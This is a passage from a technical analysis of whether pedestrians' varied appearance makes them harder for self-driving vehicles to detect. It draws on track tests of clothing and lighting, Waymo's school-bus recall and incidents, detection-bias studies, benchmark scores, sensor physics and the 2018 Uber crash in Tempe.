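Vehicles are also larger than people in the image. If a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, an object 50 metres away spans about 33 pixels for each metre of its width.

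| Road user at 50 metres | Assumed height × width | Area in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Car from behind | 1.5 × 1.8 m | about 3,000 pixels |
| Standing adult | 1.7 × 0.5 m | about 950 pixels |
| Small child | 1.1 × 0.3 m | under 400 pixels |

The car covers about eight times as much of the picture as the child, and this size difference makes the child harder to detect. A developer can reduce that difficulty by using a sharper camera, but pedestrians would still vary just as much in appearance.

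Vehicles vary more in size than people do. A small city car is under 3 metres long, and an articulated truck can be 16.5 metres. The claim that vehicles are more uniform is plausible only once they are sorted into cars, vans, buses and trucks, each with a fairly stable shape.

### How combinations multiply

Multiplying the number of values each feature can have gives the number of possible combinations. The lists below are invented examples.

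| Group | Features and number of levels | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | pose (4), body size (3), clothing (5), carried object or aid (4), grouping (3), viewing angle (4) | 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 2,880 |
| Vehicles | body type (8), state of the lights (3), viewing angle (4) | 8 × 3 × 4 = 96 |

The pedestrian list produces thirty times as many combinations as the vehicle list, but that ratio depends on what the analyst chooses to list, so it does not measure how much more people vary. Adding paint, with five levels, to the vehicle list gives 480 combinations and cuts the ratio to six. Replacing the eight body types with 200 individual models instead gives 2,400, nearly as many as the pedestrian list. The counts also include combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a small child pushing a pushchair at a run, and many that would look almost identical to a camera.

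The example does show how quickly the number of combinations grows. Adding one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a hood is up, doubles the pedestrian combinations to 5,760.

The crossing patterns that Gu and colleagues built show the same growth in real research. They began with SMIRK, a set of 4,928 simulated scenes in which a single pedestrian crosses in front of a vehicle. The pedestrians include a child and men and women in business or casual dress. Gu and colleagues then added groups of two or three. People can cross alone or in one of three group arrangements, from the left or the right, which gives eight patterns. When people cross from both sides at once, there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairings. One side can start at six different points relative to the other, which raises the number of pairings to 96 and the total number of patterns to 104.

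Those 104 patterns cover only where people start and how they are spaced. They don't include differences in clothing. If three people cross from each side and each wears one of five kinds of clothing, that single pattern has 5⁶ = 15,625 versions. According to Gu and colleagues, it is impossible to specify every combination for pedestrians, so ISO 21448 emphasizes searching for hazardous situations that nobody has yet thought of.

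A large number of combinations does not mean that people need proportionally more test cases. Software testers often try to cover every pair of levels instead of every full combination. In the illustrative lists, this takes at least 5 × 4 = 20 cases for pedestrians, because clothing and pose alone have 20 pairings. It takes at least 8 × 4 = 32 for vehicles, so they may well need more cases than pedestrians under this approach.

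Testing every pair of appearance features is enough only if no miss depends on three or more features together. That assumption looks weak for people. Software might detect children, people in dark coats and people who are crouching, yet miss a crouching child in a dark coat. The case for testing a wide range of pedestrians therefore depends on whether appearance features interact, which only experiments can establish.

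### Change over time

Pedestrians' clothing changes with the seasons, so a test set can go out of date within months. People who wore T-shirts in July wear padded coats and hoods in December, and software that passed on summer recordings then encounters outlines that were not in the test. A full year of recordings removes much of this problem, because clothes will probably look similar the following July, but the problem returns when the software is used in a different climate.

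New devices cause a more lasting change. Shared electric scooters spread through American cities from late 2017. Four of the five public datasets that Mannion compared in 2019 date from between 2012 and 2017, so they are unlikely to include many of these riders. Researchers have since built a benchmark for scooter riders, but Zhang and colleagues still describe these riders, skateboarders and users of mobility aids as underexplored, and call the lack of labelled data a key barrier.

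Vehicles on the road change in appearance more slowly than people do. Cars and light trucks in the United States are on average more than twelve years old, as are cars in the European Union. Americans buy around 16 million new cars and light trucks a year for a fleet of nearly 290 million, or one for every eighteen on the road. A little over a quarter of the fleet would be newer than a five-year-old test set, and many of those vehicles would be models the set already included. Even the growth in American SUVs that Monfort and Mueller describe, a large change for cars, was about two percentage points a year.

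Testers have to keep old vehicles in the test set when new ones arrive, because twenty-year-old vans are still on the road. The software can also misidentify a new model when it first goes on sale. But new models are easier to prepare for than new coat fashions, which arrive without notice. A new vehicle's lamps and plates will mostly be where regulations require, and a developer can obtain the vehicle and photograph it.

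### Loads, wrecks and emergency vehicles

Vehicles look regular only when people use them as intended. Two bicycles on a rear rack hide a car's outline behind shapes that the software associates with cyclists. A trailer loaded with timber may have no clear back end.

In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. The pickup had an ordinary shape, and by the company's account the error concerned its movement. Prediction software that relies on the regular behaviour of vehicles can fail badly when a vehicle moves in an unusual way.

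An overturned truck looks even less like an ordinary vehicle, because its lamps are no longer at the usual height and approaching traffic may face its roof or underside. In June 2020 a Tesla in Taiwan drove into the roof of a truck lying across a motorway. The driver reportedly told police that the car's driver assistance was on.

Emergency vehicles keep their shape, but they often stop across traffic lanes with their lights flashing, surrounded by cones and people on foot. In August 2021, American regulators opened an inquiry into Tesla's driver assistance after eleven crashes at scenes with emergency vehicles, most of them after dark. Both Tesla examples involve driver assistance, but self-driving vehicles should be tested on similar scenes, particularly on motorways, where a crash is most dangerous for the occupants.

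### School buses and the meaning of a small sign

American school buses look alike. The Autopian's opinion piece *Waymo robotaxis are still not stopping for school buses* calls them possibly the most consistent and distinct category of common vehicle on the road. But the correct response to one depends on details that change from minute to minute. When a bus stops for children, its driver switches on flashing red lights and swings out an arm with a stop sign. In Texas and other states with similar laws, approaching drivers must then stop and remain stopped.

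American rules require the sign to be at least 45 centimetres across. At 50 metres, a sign of that size is about 15 pixels wide with the camera described above. It covers about 225 pixels, less than 3% of the roughly 8,000 covered by the back of the bus. Software could detect every school bus in a test set without ever recognising whether the sign was out, and its recall would still be 100%.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows several ways a self-driving vehicle can fail after it has detected a bus. NHTSA opened an evaluation in October 2025 after a robotaxi in Atlanta passed a stopped school bus that had its stop arm out while students were getting off. Waymo said its car could not see the lights or the sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. Because Waymo's fleet drives about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents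 were highly likely to have happened already.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles for a different fault, which it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The vehicles had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Some vehicles then slowed or stopped for a school bus, classified themselves as blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its arm was still out. In the first known case, on 22 September, the vehicle slowed to 5 mph before driving on.

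Waymo attributed the fault to prediction and decision-making, and said the sensors that detect vulnerable road users worked throughout. The company knew of twelve citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Working sensors would still offer limited protection to a child about to step out from in front of the bus, because no sensor on the far side can detect a child the bus is hiding.

Waymo finished installing its correction on 17 November 2025, but violations continued. The Austin school district had counted 24 by the middle of January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The district had also supplied seven buses from different makers for Waymo's tests. If differences in how buses look had been the main problem, those tests should have helped.

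The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the later incidents, which involved a human error. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, an empty Waymo was approaching a school bus from the opposite direction on a road in Austin with no central divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the arms were still out.

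Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved, and there was no crash. The software had evidently detected enough to stop and send the relevant question to a worker, but it then acted on the worker's wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is still unclear why the vehicle needed to send the question and what the worker could see.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the intended problem. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The agency will examine both the fix and the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

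Citations are an imperfect measure, because somebody must record a violation and report it to the police. Waymo also operates in Los Angeles, where the school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents around its buses. The vehicles may have behaved better there, or fewer people may have recorded violations.

### How far vehicles change less

In ordinary traffic, people vary more in appearance than vehicles. A moving car keeps its shape from frame to frame, has the same lights in every season and resembles thousands of others, while pedestrians change shape as they move, dress differently by season and look less alike. The difference is less clear for trucks with loads and trailers, and the generalization fails at a crash scene. School bus bodies hardly vary, but their uniformity doesn't show whether a self-driving vehicle must stop, which depends on a small sign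 and some lamps.

Ordinary driving also captures more of the variety in people than in vehicles. A developer who records a typical week in a city will collect examples of coats, pushchairs, groups and umbrellas, although wheelchair users may still be few. The same recordings will probably include no overturned truck. They will show many vehicles in their most uniform states but very few in the states that are dangerous to misread, so testers have to stage or simulate those. For school buses, they need separate sets of test cases for buses with the stop arm in, with the arm out, and with the sign partly hidden, and a record of whether the self-driving vehicle stayed stopped.

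## What tests have found when people's appearance changes

Track tests of driver-assistance cars show that the effect of clothing on detection sometimes depends on the light, and that an outfit that helps one car detect a person can cause another car to miss them.

### Reflective clothing at night

The most detailed clothing tests come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small SUVs, a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each drove at 40 km/h in the dark towards an adult dummy crossing its path, and would have hit the dummy if it had not braked. All three cars had cameras, and two also had radar.

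The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a highly reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and joints. Strips in those places help human drivers recognise the pattern of a person walking. Kidd and Spivey tested each outfit with no street lighting, with 10 lux at the crossing, and with 20 lux, the level American federal guidance recommends. The cars used low beams, except in some runs with black clothes and no street lighting, when they used high beams.

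The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs, but the rate varied widely between them. The Subaru hit it in 2% of 53 runs, the Honda in 84% of 55 and the Mazda in 88% of 59. The table shows the average percentage of their speed that the Honda and the Mazda lost before reaching the dummy, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A figure of 100% would mean that the car always stopped in time.

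| Car and street lighting | Black, low beams | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | not tested |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | not tested |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | not tested |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | not tested |

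Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the dummy with reflective strips, however bright the street lighting. Both hit it at about 40 km/h, a speed at which a pedestrian's risk of serious injury is roughly one in three, based on the American injury curve. The Mazda did slow for the dummy in the same black clothes without strips, so the strips made its performance worse. The Subaru's only collision also involved strips, though the car had slowed by more than 80% before impact.

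Clothing and light interact in these results. White clothes didn't improve the Honda's result on an unlit road, but with 10 lux of street lighting they gave it the best result of any outfit. The reflective jacket helped the Mazda when there was little or no street lighting, but at 20 lux the car slowed more for plain black clothes. Testing every pair of features would have found both effects, while varying the clothes only on an unlit road and the lighting only with black clothes would have missed them. The tests don't show whether some misses happen only when three features are combined.

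Nobody has explained why two of the cars failed in the tests with the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated strips on black cloth as separate pieces instead of a whole person. They could not check this because their instruments recorded how the cars moved, not what the software detected. At least one of the two cars had radar and still didn't brake.

It is also unclear why the Honda did better with white clothes at 10 lux than at 20. Chance may be part of the reason, since each figure in the table combines two crossing directions with at most three runs each, and Kidd and Spivey ran no significance tests. The failure with strips is more convincing because it happened with both cars at every lighting level.

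The standard IIHS evaluation gave little indication of these results. Its dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the night version. Kidd and Spivey worry that fixed dummy specifications encourage carmakers to design narrowly for them.

### Fluorescent work clothes

Real road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright orange or yellow fabric. The American motoring organisation AAA tested this kind of clothing nine months later in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years approached a crossing adult dummy at 40 km/h. The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. At night the cars used low beams on a road without street lighting. AAA ran each combination of conditions five times, and the table shows in how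 many runs the car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Day, ordinary | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All cars, out of 20 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

At night, high-visibility clothing helped the Malibu but appears to have hurt the Accord's performance, although the totals suggest that the clothing makes almost no difference. The Accord braked in three of five night runs with ordinary clothes and in none with the work clothes. If three responses were spread at random over ten runs, all three would fall in the ordinary-clothes runs about one time in twelve, so the Accord's result is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger when combined with the IIHS tests, in which another Honda model failed to brake for two other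 reflective outfits. The Accord avoided the dummy in all ten daytime runs, so the problem seems to occur only when it is dark and the clothing is reflective.

In five daytime runs, the dummy in ordinary clothes always triggered the Tesla's warning but never its emergency brake. The test driver lifted off the accelerator after each warning, and in three runs the motor's braking slowed the car enough to avoid contact. In the other two, the car hit the dummy even though its software had evidently detected something.

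Developers of self-driving vehicles can check for this specific problem. Robotaxis will encounter people on foot in reflective work clothes, in lanes with moving traffic at night, and at least two recent production cars did not react to such clothes.

### Umbrellas, backpacks and snow

Canadian government engineers had earlier tested a wider range of changes, running more than 1,000 track tests with 13 driver-assistance cars from 2019 to 2021. They started from Euro NCAP's procedures and its two pedestrian dummies, an adult man and a seven-year-old child. For most variations, they first found the highest speed at which a car reliably avoided the plain dummy, then repeated the run about five times with the dummy or its surroundings changed. At that speed, even a slight delay causes a collision, so a car that hits a dummy carrying an umbrella might avoid it when driving slower.

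Changing the dummy's outline impaired the cars' ability to avoid collisions more than changing its colour did. When the adult dummy wore a hat and a jacket, two of four cars did as well as before or better, and the other two did worse. After the engineers added a bag and an umbrella, all five cars they tested avoided fewer collisions. Three of them hit the dummy so hard that the engineers cut the speed by 5 km/h. Putting a backpack on the child dummy had one of the largest effects, and one car avoided the dummy only once in six attempts.

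Jacket colour made no significant difference in the Canadian clothing tests, whereas the Honda responded to white clothes in the IIHS tests. Lighting may explain the difference. The Canadian tests were run by day, when a camera has enough light to separate a dark jacket from most backgrounds, which it may not have at night. The importance of outline also fits Kidd and Spivey's suspicion that reflective strips break up the human shape.

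Most cars also hit the dummies more often when only the contrast with the background changed. With snow behind the adult dummy, four of five cars hit it more often, and three of four did so with the child dummy. The engineers kept the track surface in good condition for braking, so slippery roads don't explain the extra collisions. Both cars tested with a parked car behind the child dummy's path also hit it more often.

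Cars had less difficulty with some unusual road users. Two cars warned at least as early for a dummy on a scooter as for one on foot, though an early warning doesn't show that the software would predict a scooter rider's path correctly. Results were mixed for two cars tested with groups of pedestrians.

The engineers could not see inside the cars' software, so they used the timing of the collision warning to estimate when each car had detected the dummy. This measure has limits, since two cars warned earlier for the dummy with the umbrella than for the plain one but still hit the one with the umbrella more often. Their software may have required higher confidence to brake than to sound an alarm, or the cause may lie outside perception.

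Darkness had the broadest effect. For each of the 11 cars the engineers tested at night, the highest speed at which the car could avoid the dummy or warn about it fell in at least one scenario. For eight of the cars, it fell in every scenario tested.

### Children, skin tone and gender

Track tests use one or two body shapes. Images of real streets contain thousands of people, so researchers can use them to compare how often software detects people in different groups. These comparisons don't show whether a vehicle would brake.

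In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues ran eight detection programs on 8,311 camera images from four sets of street recordings. They labelled 20,115 people as adults or children and 16,070 as male or female, and used existing skin-tone labels for 3,513. They left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or substantially hidden. A person counted as detected if the area shared by the program's box and the correct box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

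In the final version of the study, the programs missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The often-quoted difference of 20.14% is in percentage points; the programs were 85% more likely to miss a child than an adult. The gap was almost the same in the first version, at 19.67 points. In that version, all eight programs missed children more often, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of program and dataset.

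The skin-tone gap, by contrast, nearly disappeared between the study's first and final versions. In the first version, the programs missed dark-skinned people 7.52 points more often than light-skinned people, a finding featured in the title. In the final version, the gap is 0.44 points. Most of the original average came from two of the eight programs, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 30.71 and 28.03 points. The other six averaged about a quarter of a point. Anyone who cites the study for a large skin-tone gap is relying on a figure that the researchers later replaced. Individual programs can still have a gap even when the average is negligible, so a developer has to test its own software.

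Gender made little difference overall in either version. The programs missed women more often than men by 1.10 points in the first version and 1.19 in the final one. In the first version, the gap averaged 3.5 points at night, when all eight programs missed women more often, and there was almost no gap by day.

The eight programs date from 2015 to 2021 and work on single camera images, so none of the results here measure what a current robotaxi misses. The figures for children are also based on just 591 children, about 3% of the people with age labels. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 71 children at night, too few for a precise miss rate.

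### Small in the picture or unusual in shape

A child could be hard to detect because children look different from adults, in which case more pictures of children in the training data would help. If the problem is instead that a child fills fewer pixels, a sharper camera or a lower speed would help.

Li and colleagues favour size as the reason detection software misses children more often. They found that children and missed pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes in the images. This is suggestive, but it doesn't separate size from rarity in the training data, because software trained on few children would also miss more small people.

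The tests left out anyone who appeared less than 50 pixels tall, which further complicates the comparison between children and adults. With any ordinary camera, a child 1.1 metres tall falls below 50 pixels at about 65% of the distance at which a 1.7-metre adult does, so the limit removes distant children but keeps adults at the same distance. If children and adults were spread along the streets in a similar way, the children who counted were closer to the camera on average than the adults, yet the programs still missed a larger share of the children. At equal distances, the gap was probably larger than 20 points.

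A cleaner test would compare children and adults whose bounding boxes are equally tall. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) uses this kind of control to study how pose and occlusion (body parts hidden from the camera) affect eight detectors, including YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector released in 2025. If the gap between children and adults disappeared under the same control, the cause would be children's smaller size in the image rather than variety in appearance. Any remaining gap would directly support the variability premise.

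The effect of light is easier to size up. In the first version of their study, Li and colleagues give these average miss rates:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 21.70% | 41.86% |
| Children | 43.75% | 68.49% |

The programs missed children by day about as often as they missed adults at night. Some of the night pictures come from different streets, so darkness may not explain the whole increase in misses at night. The gap between the miss rates for children and adults grew from 22 percentage points by day to 27 at night, but the ratio between them fell from 2.0 to 1.6. In these tests, the effects of darkness and of being a child seem closer to additive than multiplicative.

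The braking tests also suggest that lighting affects performance. In AAA's results, six fewer runs out of 20 succeeded at night than by day, in both ordinary and high-visibility clothes. Changing the clothes changed the day and night totals by one each. Headlights matter for the same reason. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* describes tests of eight small SUVs on a fully dark track, first with high beams and then with low beams. According to Kidd and Spivey, earlier research found that cars with their high beams on performed about as well at night as by day. Based on crash records, IIHS credits pedestrian emergency braking with a 27% cut in pedestrian crashes overall but a negligible effect on dark roads.

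Weather and distance can make perception fail even when the object stays the same. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-based detection programs on stop signs, mostly in simulation. Fog and a low sun reduced performance the most. Partly covering the sign made the programs less consistent, and combining this with bad weather reduced performance. All of these effects grew with distance. Stop signs look much the same, so variety in appearance cannot explain those losses. The results don't show how much harder fog makes it to detect a person, since a walking pedestrian offers cues that a sign lacks.

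On average, light and a pedestrian's size in the image matter more than clothing, but clothing can still cause failures. When the dummy wore reflective strips, neither the Honda nor the Mazda braked at any level of street lighting tested. A developer with a limited number of test runs should vary light and distance first, then try different outfits and carried objects in the dark and distant cases, where they are most likely to cause a miss.

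None of these clothing and demographic tests measured how well a system detects wheelchair users. The track tests used walking dummies and a standing scooter rider, and Li and colleagues did not label mobility aids. For people whose outlines differ most from a standing adult's, the premise that varied appearance makes detection harder is still inferred from their shape.

### Do pedestrians score lower than cars?

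If variety in appearance makes people harder to detect, pedestrians should score lower than cars on public benchmarks, where research groups run their software on the same recordings. The usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as software finds more of the objects present and reports fewer that aren't there. A score of 86 therefore doesn't mean that the software found 86% of pedestrians.

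The table compares published test scores on two benchmarks. KITTI was recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany, and nuScenes in Boston and Singapore. The software has to locate each object in three dimensions. The KITTI scores are for its middle difficulty level.

| Software and benchmark | Sensor | Car | Pedestrian | Bicycle or cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (2019), KITTI | Lidar | 75.0 | 43.5 | 59.1 |
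| PointPillars, nuScenes | Lidar | 68.4 | 59.7 | 1.1 |
| TransFusion-L (2022), nuScenes | Lidar | 86.2 | 86.1 | 44.2 |
| FCOS3D (2021), nuScenes | Camera | 52.4 | 39.7 | 29.8 |

On nuScenes, pedestrians score almost the same as cars with the better lidar software, but about 13 points lower with a camera. Bicycles score far below cars with either sensor. These programs are several years old and newer ones score higher, but their results show that pedestrians are not always harder to detect than cars.

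The two PointPillars rows also show that a class score may reveal little about appearance. On KITTI, the program scored 16 points higher on cyclists than on pedestrians, but on nuScenes it scored 59 points lower. Cyclists in Boston and Karlsruhe don't look different enough to explain the reversal.

Part of the explanation is the matching rule, which decides whether a detection counts. KITTI requires a 70% overlap between the detected and correct boxes for cars, and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. Suppose the software places each box 30 centimetres too far to one side. Seen from above, a car 1.8 metres wide still has an overlap of 1.5 ÷ 2.1, or 71%, and passes. A pedestrian whose box is 0.7 metres wide has an overlap of 0.4 ÷ 1.0, or 40%, and counts as missed despite the lower threshold, although a vehicle would still brake for that pedestrian. The nuScenes rule instead measures the distance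 between the centres of the boxes, with limits from 0.5 to 4 metres, so both detections would count. It also scores cars out to 50 metres but pedestrians and bicycles only to 40, so failing to detect people farther away doesn't lower the score.

The number of training examples explains more. The public part of nuScenes contains about 490,000 labelled boxes around cars and 220,000 around pedestrians, but only about 12,000 around bicycles. Its bicycle class also includes parked bicycles without riders, so a low score on that class doesn't measure how often a detector misses cyclists. An object's size also affects detection, especially by cameras.

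The variability premise concerns differences within a class, so nearly equal scores for cars and pedestrians don't refute it. About 95% of the nuScenes pedestrian boxes contain ordinary adults and fewer than 1% contain children, so the software could miss most of the children with little change in its pedestrian score. Wheelchair users don't affect the score because the benchmark leaves them out of the pedestrian class.

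A direct test would compare how much one detector's scores vary across kinds of pedestrian with how much they vary across kinds of vehicle, at the same distances and in the same light. The available scores for vehicles vary widely. TransFusion-L scored 86.2 on cars, 66.3 on buses, 56.7 on trucks and 28.2 on construction vehicles. Construction vehicles such as excavators are factory-made, as cars are, but they are rare on the road, so software has few examples to learn from. Wheelchair users may be hard to detect for the same reason. If so, collecting more examples of them would help more than adding variety among standing adults.

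## What lidar, radar and general obstacle detection solve and what they leave

A vehicle can avoid hitting a person by detecting that something is in its way, without recognising it as a person. Camera software has to learn from examples what people look like, but a laser pulse bounces off a wheelchair user much as it does off anyone else. If lidar and radar can detect people whatever they wear or carry, appearance variability is mainly a camera problem, and the second premise is much weaker.

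### What each sensor records

Suppose a lidar takes a measurement every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.4 degrees vertically, roughly as older spinning models do. At 50 metres, neighbouring points are about 17 centimetres apart horizontally and 35 centimetres vertically. The table shows how many points would land on each road user in one scan. It also gives rough values for radar cross-section, which measures how strongly an object reflects radar and varies a lot with angle.

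| Road user at 50 metres | Assumed height × width | Lidar points per scan | Radar cross-section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car from behind | 1.5 × 1.8 m | 44 | about 10 m² |
| Cyclist from behind | 1.7 × 0.6 m | 17 | about 1 m² |
| Standing adult | 1.7 × 0.5 m | 14 | about 0.5 m² |
| Small child | 1.1 × 0.3 m | 5 | about 0.2 m² |

The car receives eight times as many points as the child, the same ratio as for camera pixels. Lidar therefore helps a lot with detecting dark coats at night, but small size remains a problem. The child's five points are enough to show that something is there but hardly enough to identify it. Newer lidars have finer resolution, and a spacing of 0.1 degrees in both directions would put about 43 points on the same child.

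Clothing still has some effect on lidar. Dark fabric can return less laser light, which shortens the detection range, and reflective strips can return so much that false points appear around them. Many pulses also pass through the gaps in a bicycle seen from the side.

Radar works in darkness and most fog, and it directly measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. Its echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so it can detect an object that reflects a twentieth as much at a little under half the range. On the table's figures, a radar that can just detect a car at 200 metres can detect an adult at about 95 metres and a small child at about 75. A person walking straight across the road moves neither toward nor away from the car, apart from the swing of their arms and legs, so radar measures much the same speed for them as for a signpost. Software that ignores stationary echoes,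 to avoid braking for bridges and manhole covers, may ignore the pedestrian too.

Thermal cameras record heat, so they work without street lighting, and a person usually stands out on a cool night. The contrast shrinks when the road is as warm as the person, as it can be on a summer evening in Phoenix. A thick coat also hides much of the body's heat.

None of these sensors reliably detects a child behind a parked van. *Vulnerable Road User Detection and Safety Enhancement* (Silva, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) describes roadside sensors that could send a vehicle information about what its own sensors cannot detect, though this would help only on streets that have them.

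### How much fusion helps

Fusion means combining the sensors' signals. Software can do this early, by feeding camera pixels and lidar points into one network, or late, by producing separate detections from each sensor and then matching them.

Suppose the camera software misses 10% of people and the lidar software misses 5%. If the misses are unrelated, both miss the same person in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of cases. If the camera software misses everyone the lidar software misses, the figure is 5%. Darkness affects only the camera, which keeps the figure closer to 0.5%, but a parked van blocks both sensors and a distant child appears small to both. Developers therefore have to measure how often both miss the same person at the same moment, because multiplying the separate miss rates can make the combination look far safer than it is.

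The result also depends on the rule for combining detections. If the vehicle accepts any object that either sensor reports, it misses few people but keeps both sensors' false detections. If it requires both sensors to agree, it removes many false detections but misses 14.5% of people when the sensors' errors are unrelated, which is more than either sensor misses alone.

### Detecting occupied space

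General obstacle detection leaves out the question of what an object is. The software divides the space around the vehicle into cells, perhaps 20 centimetres across, and estimates the probability that something occupies each one. A laser pulse that returns from a cell raises the probability, and a pulse that passes through lowers it. A simple version updates the odds with each scan:

new odds = old odds × p ÷ (1 − p),

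where p is how strongly one return suggests that the cell is occupied. If p is 70% and the software starts with even odds, the probability rises to 70% after one scan, 84% after two, 93% after three and 97% after four. Cameras can also supply these estimates, and Tesla presented a camera-based occupancy network in 2022.

General obstacle detection makes much of the variety in appearance irrelevant for anything already in the vehicle's lane. A person carrying a mattress, a wheelchair user and an overturned truck all occupy space, so the vehicle can brake for them even if it has no category for them. Testers still need such cases, but mainly to check that the objects return enough signal to be detected.

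General obstacle detection can also cause false braking. Steam from a manhole, spray from a truck, blowing leaves and a drifting plastic bag can all reflect laser pulses. A vehicle that scans ten times a second makes 36,000 scans an hour. If one scan in a million wrongly shows an obstacle in its path, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 2,000 such vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would brake unnecessarily about 720 times a day.

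Unnecessary braking can injure the people that detection is meant to protect. In 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its test vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists rear-ended them.

Waiting for more evidence reduces false braking but delays necessary braking. With a threshold of 95%, the software in the example reacts on the fourth scan, 0.3 seconds after the first. In the earlier braking example, a delay of that length more than doubled the pedestrian's risk of serious injury. A classifier that recognises a person from one clear image can justify braking sooner, so identifying an object still has some value even when it is already in the vehicle's path.

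### What an unnamed obstacle might do next

Class matters more for objects that are not yet in the way. Suppose something stands at the kerb, two metres from the vehicle's path. If it could move into the path in time t, the highest speed at which the vehicle can always either pass first or stop is

speed = 2 × deceleration × (t − delay before braking).

The vehicle brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second, as before. An adult walking at 5 km/h needs 1.44 seconds, so the vehicle can pass at up to 47 km/h. A child who runs out at 3 m/s needs 0.67 seconds, which limits the vehicle to about 8 km/h. The formula leaves out the length of the vehicle and the time a person takes to get moving, but including them would not remove the contrast between the two speed limits.

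Software that detects only that a space is occupied must either treat the object as stationary, which is right for a litter bin but dangerous for a child, or treat every bin as a child and drive very slowly through the city. A cyclist poses a different problem, because a bicycle is fast but cannot move directly sideways. It will probably continue along the road, perhaps swerving around a parked car.

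An object's path is easier to predict once it is moving, because the software can extend the motion without knowing the object's class. When software lets the class override that motion, the result can be fatal, as it was in the collision in Tempe, Arizona.

### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The vehicle was driving itself at about 72 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat. The table uses data from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

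| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled her | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
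| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

Consistent with the objection, radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact.

The failure came after detection, in predicting the woman's path. The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It assumed that an "other" object would stay put, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane. Neither assumption allowed for a woman walking steadily across the road.

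With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 39 metres to stop from 72 km/h, a distance it covers at that speed in just under two seconds. While the car could still have stopped in time, every prediction the software made placed her outside the car's path.

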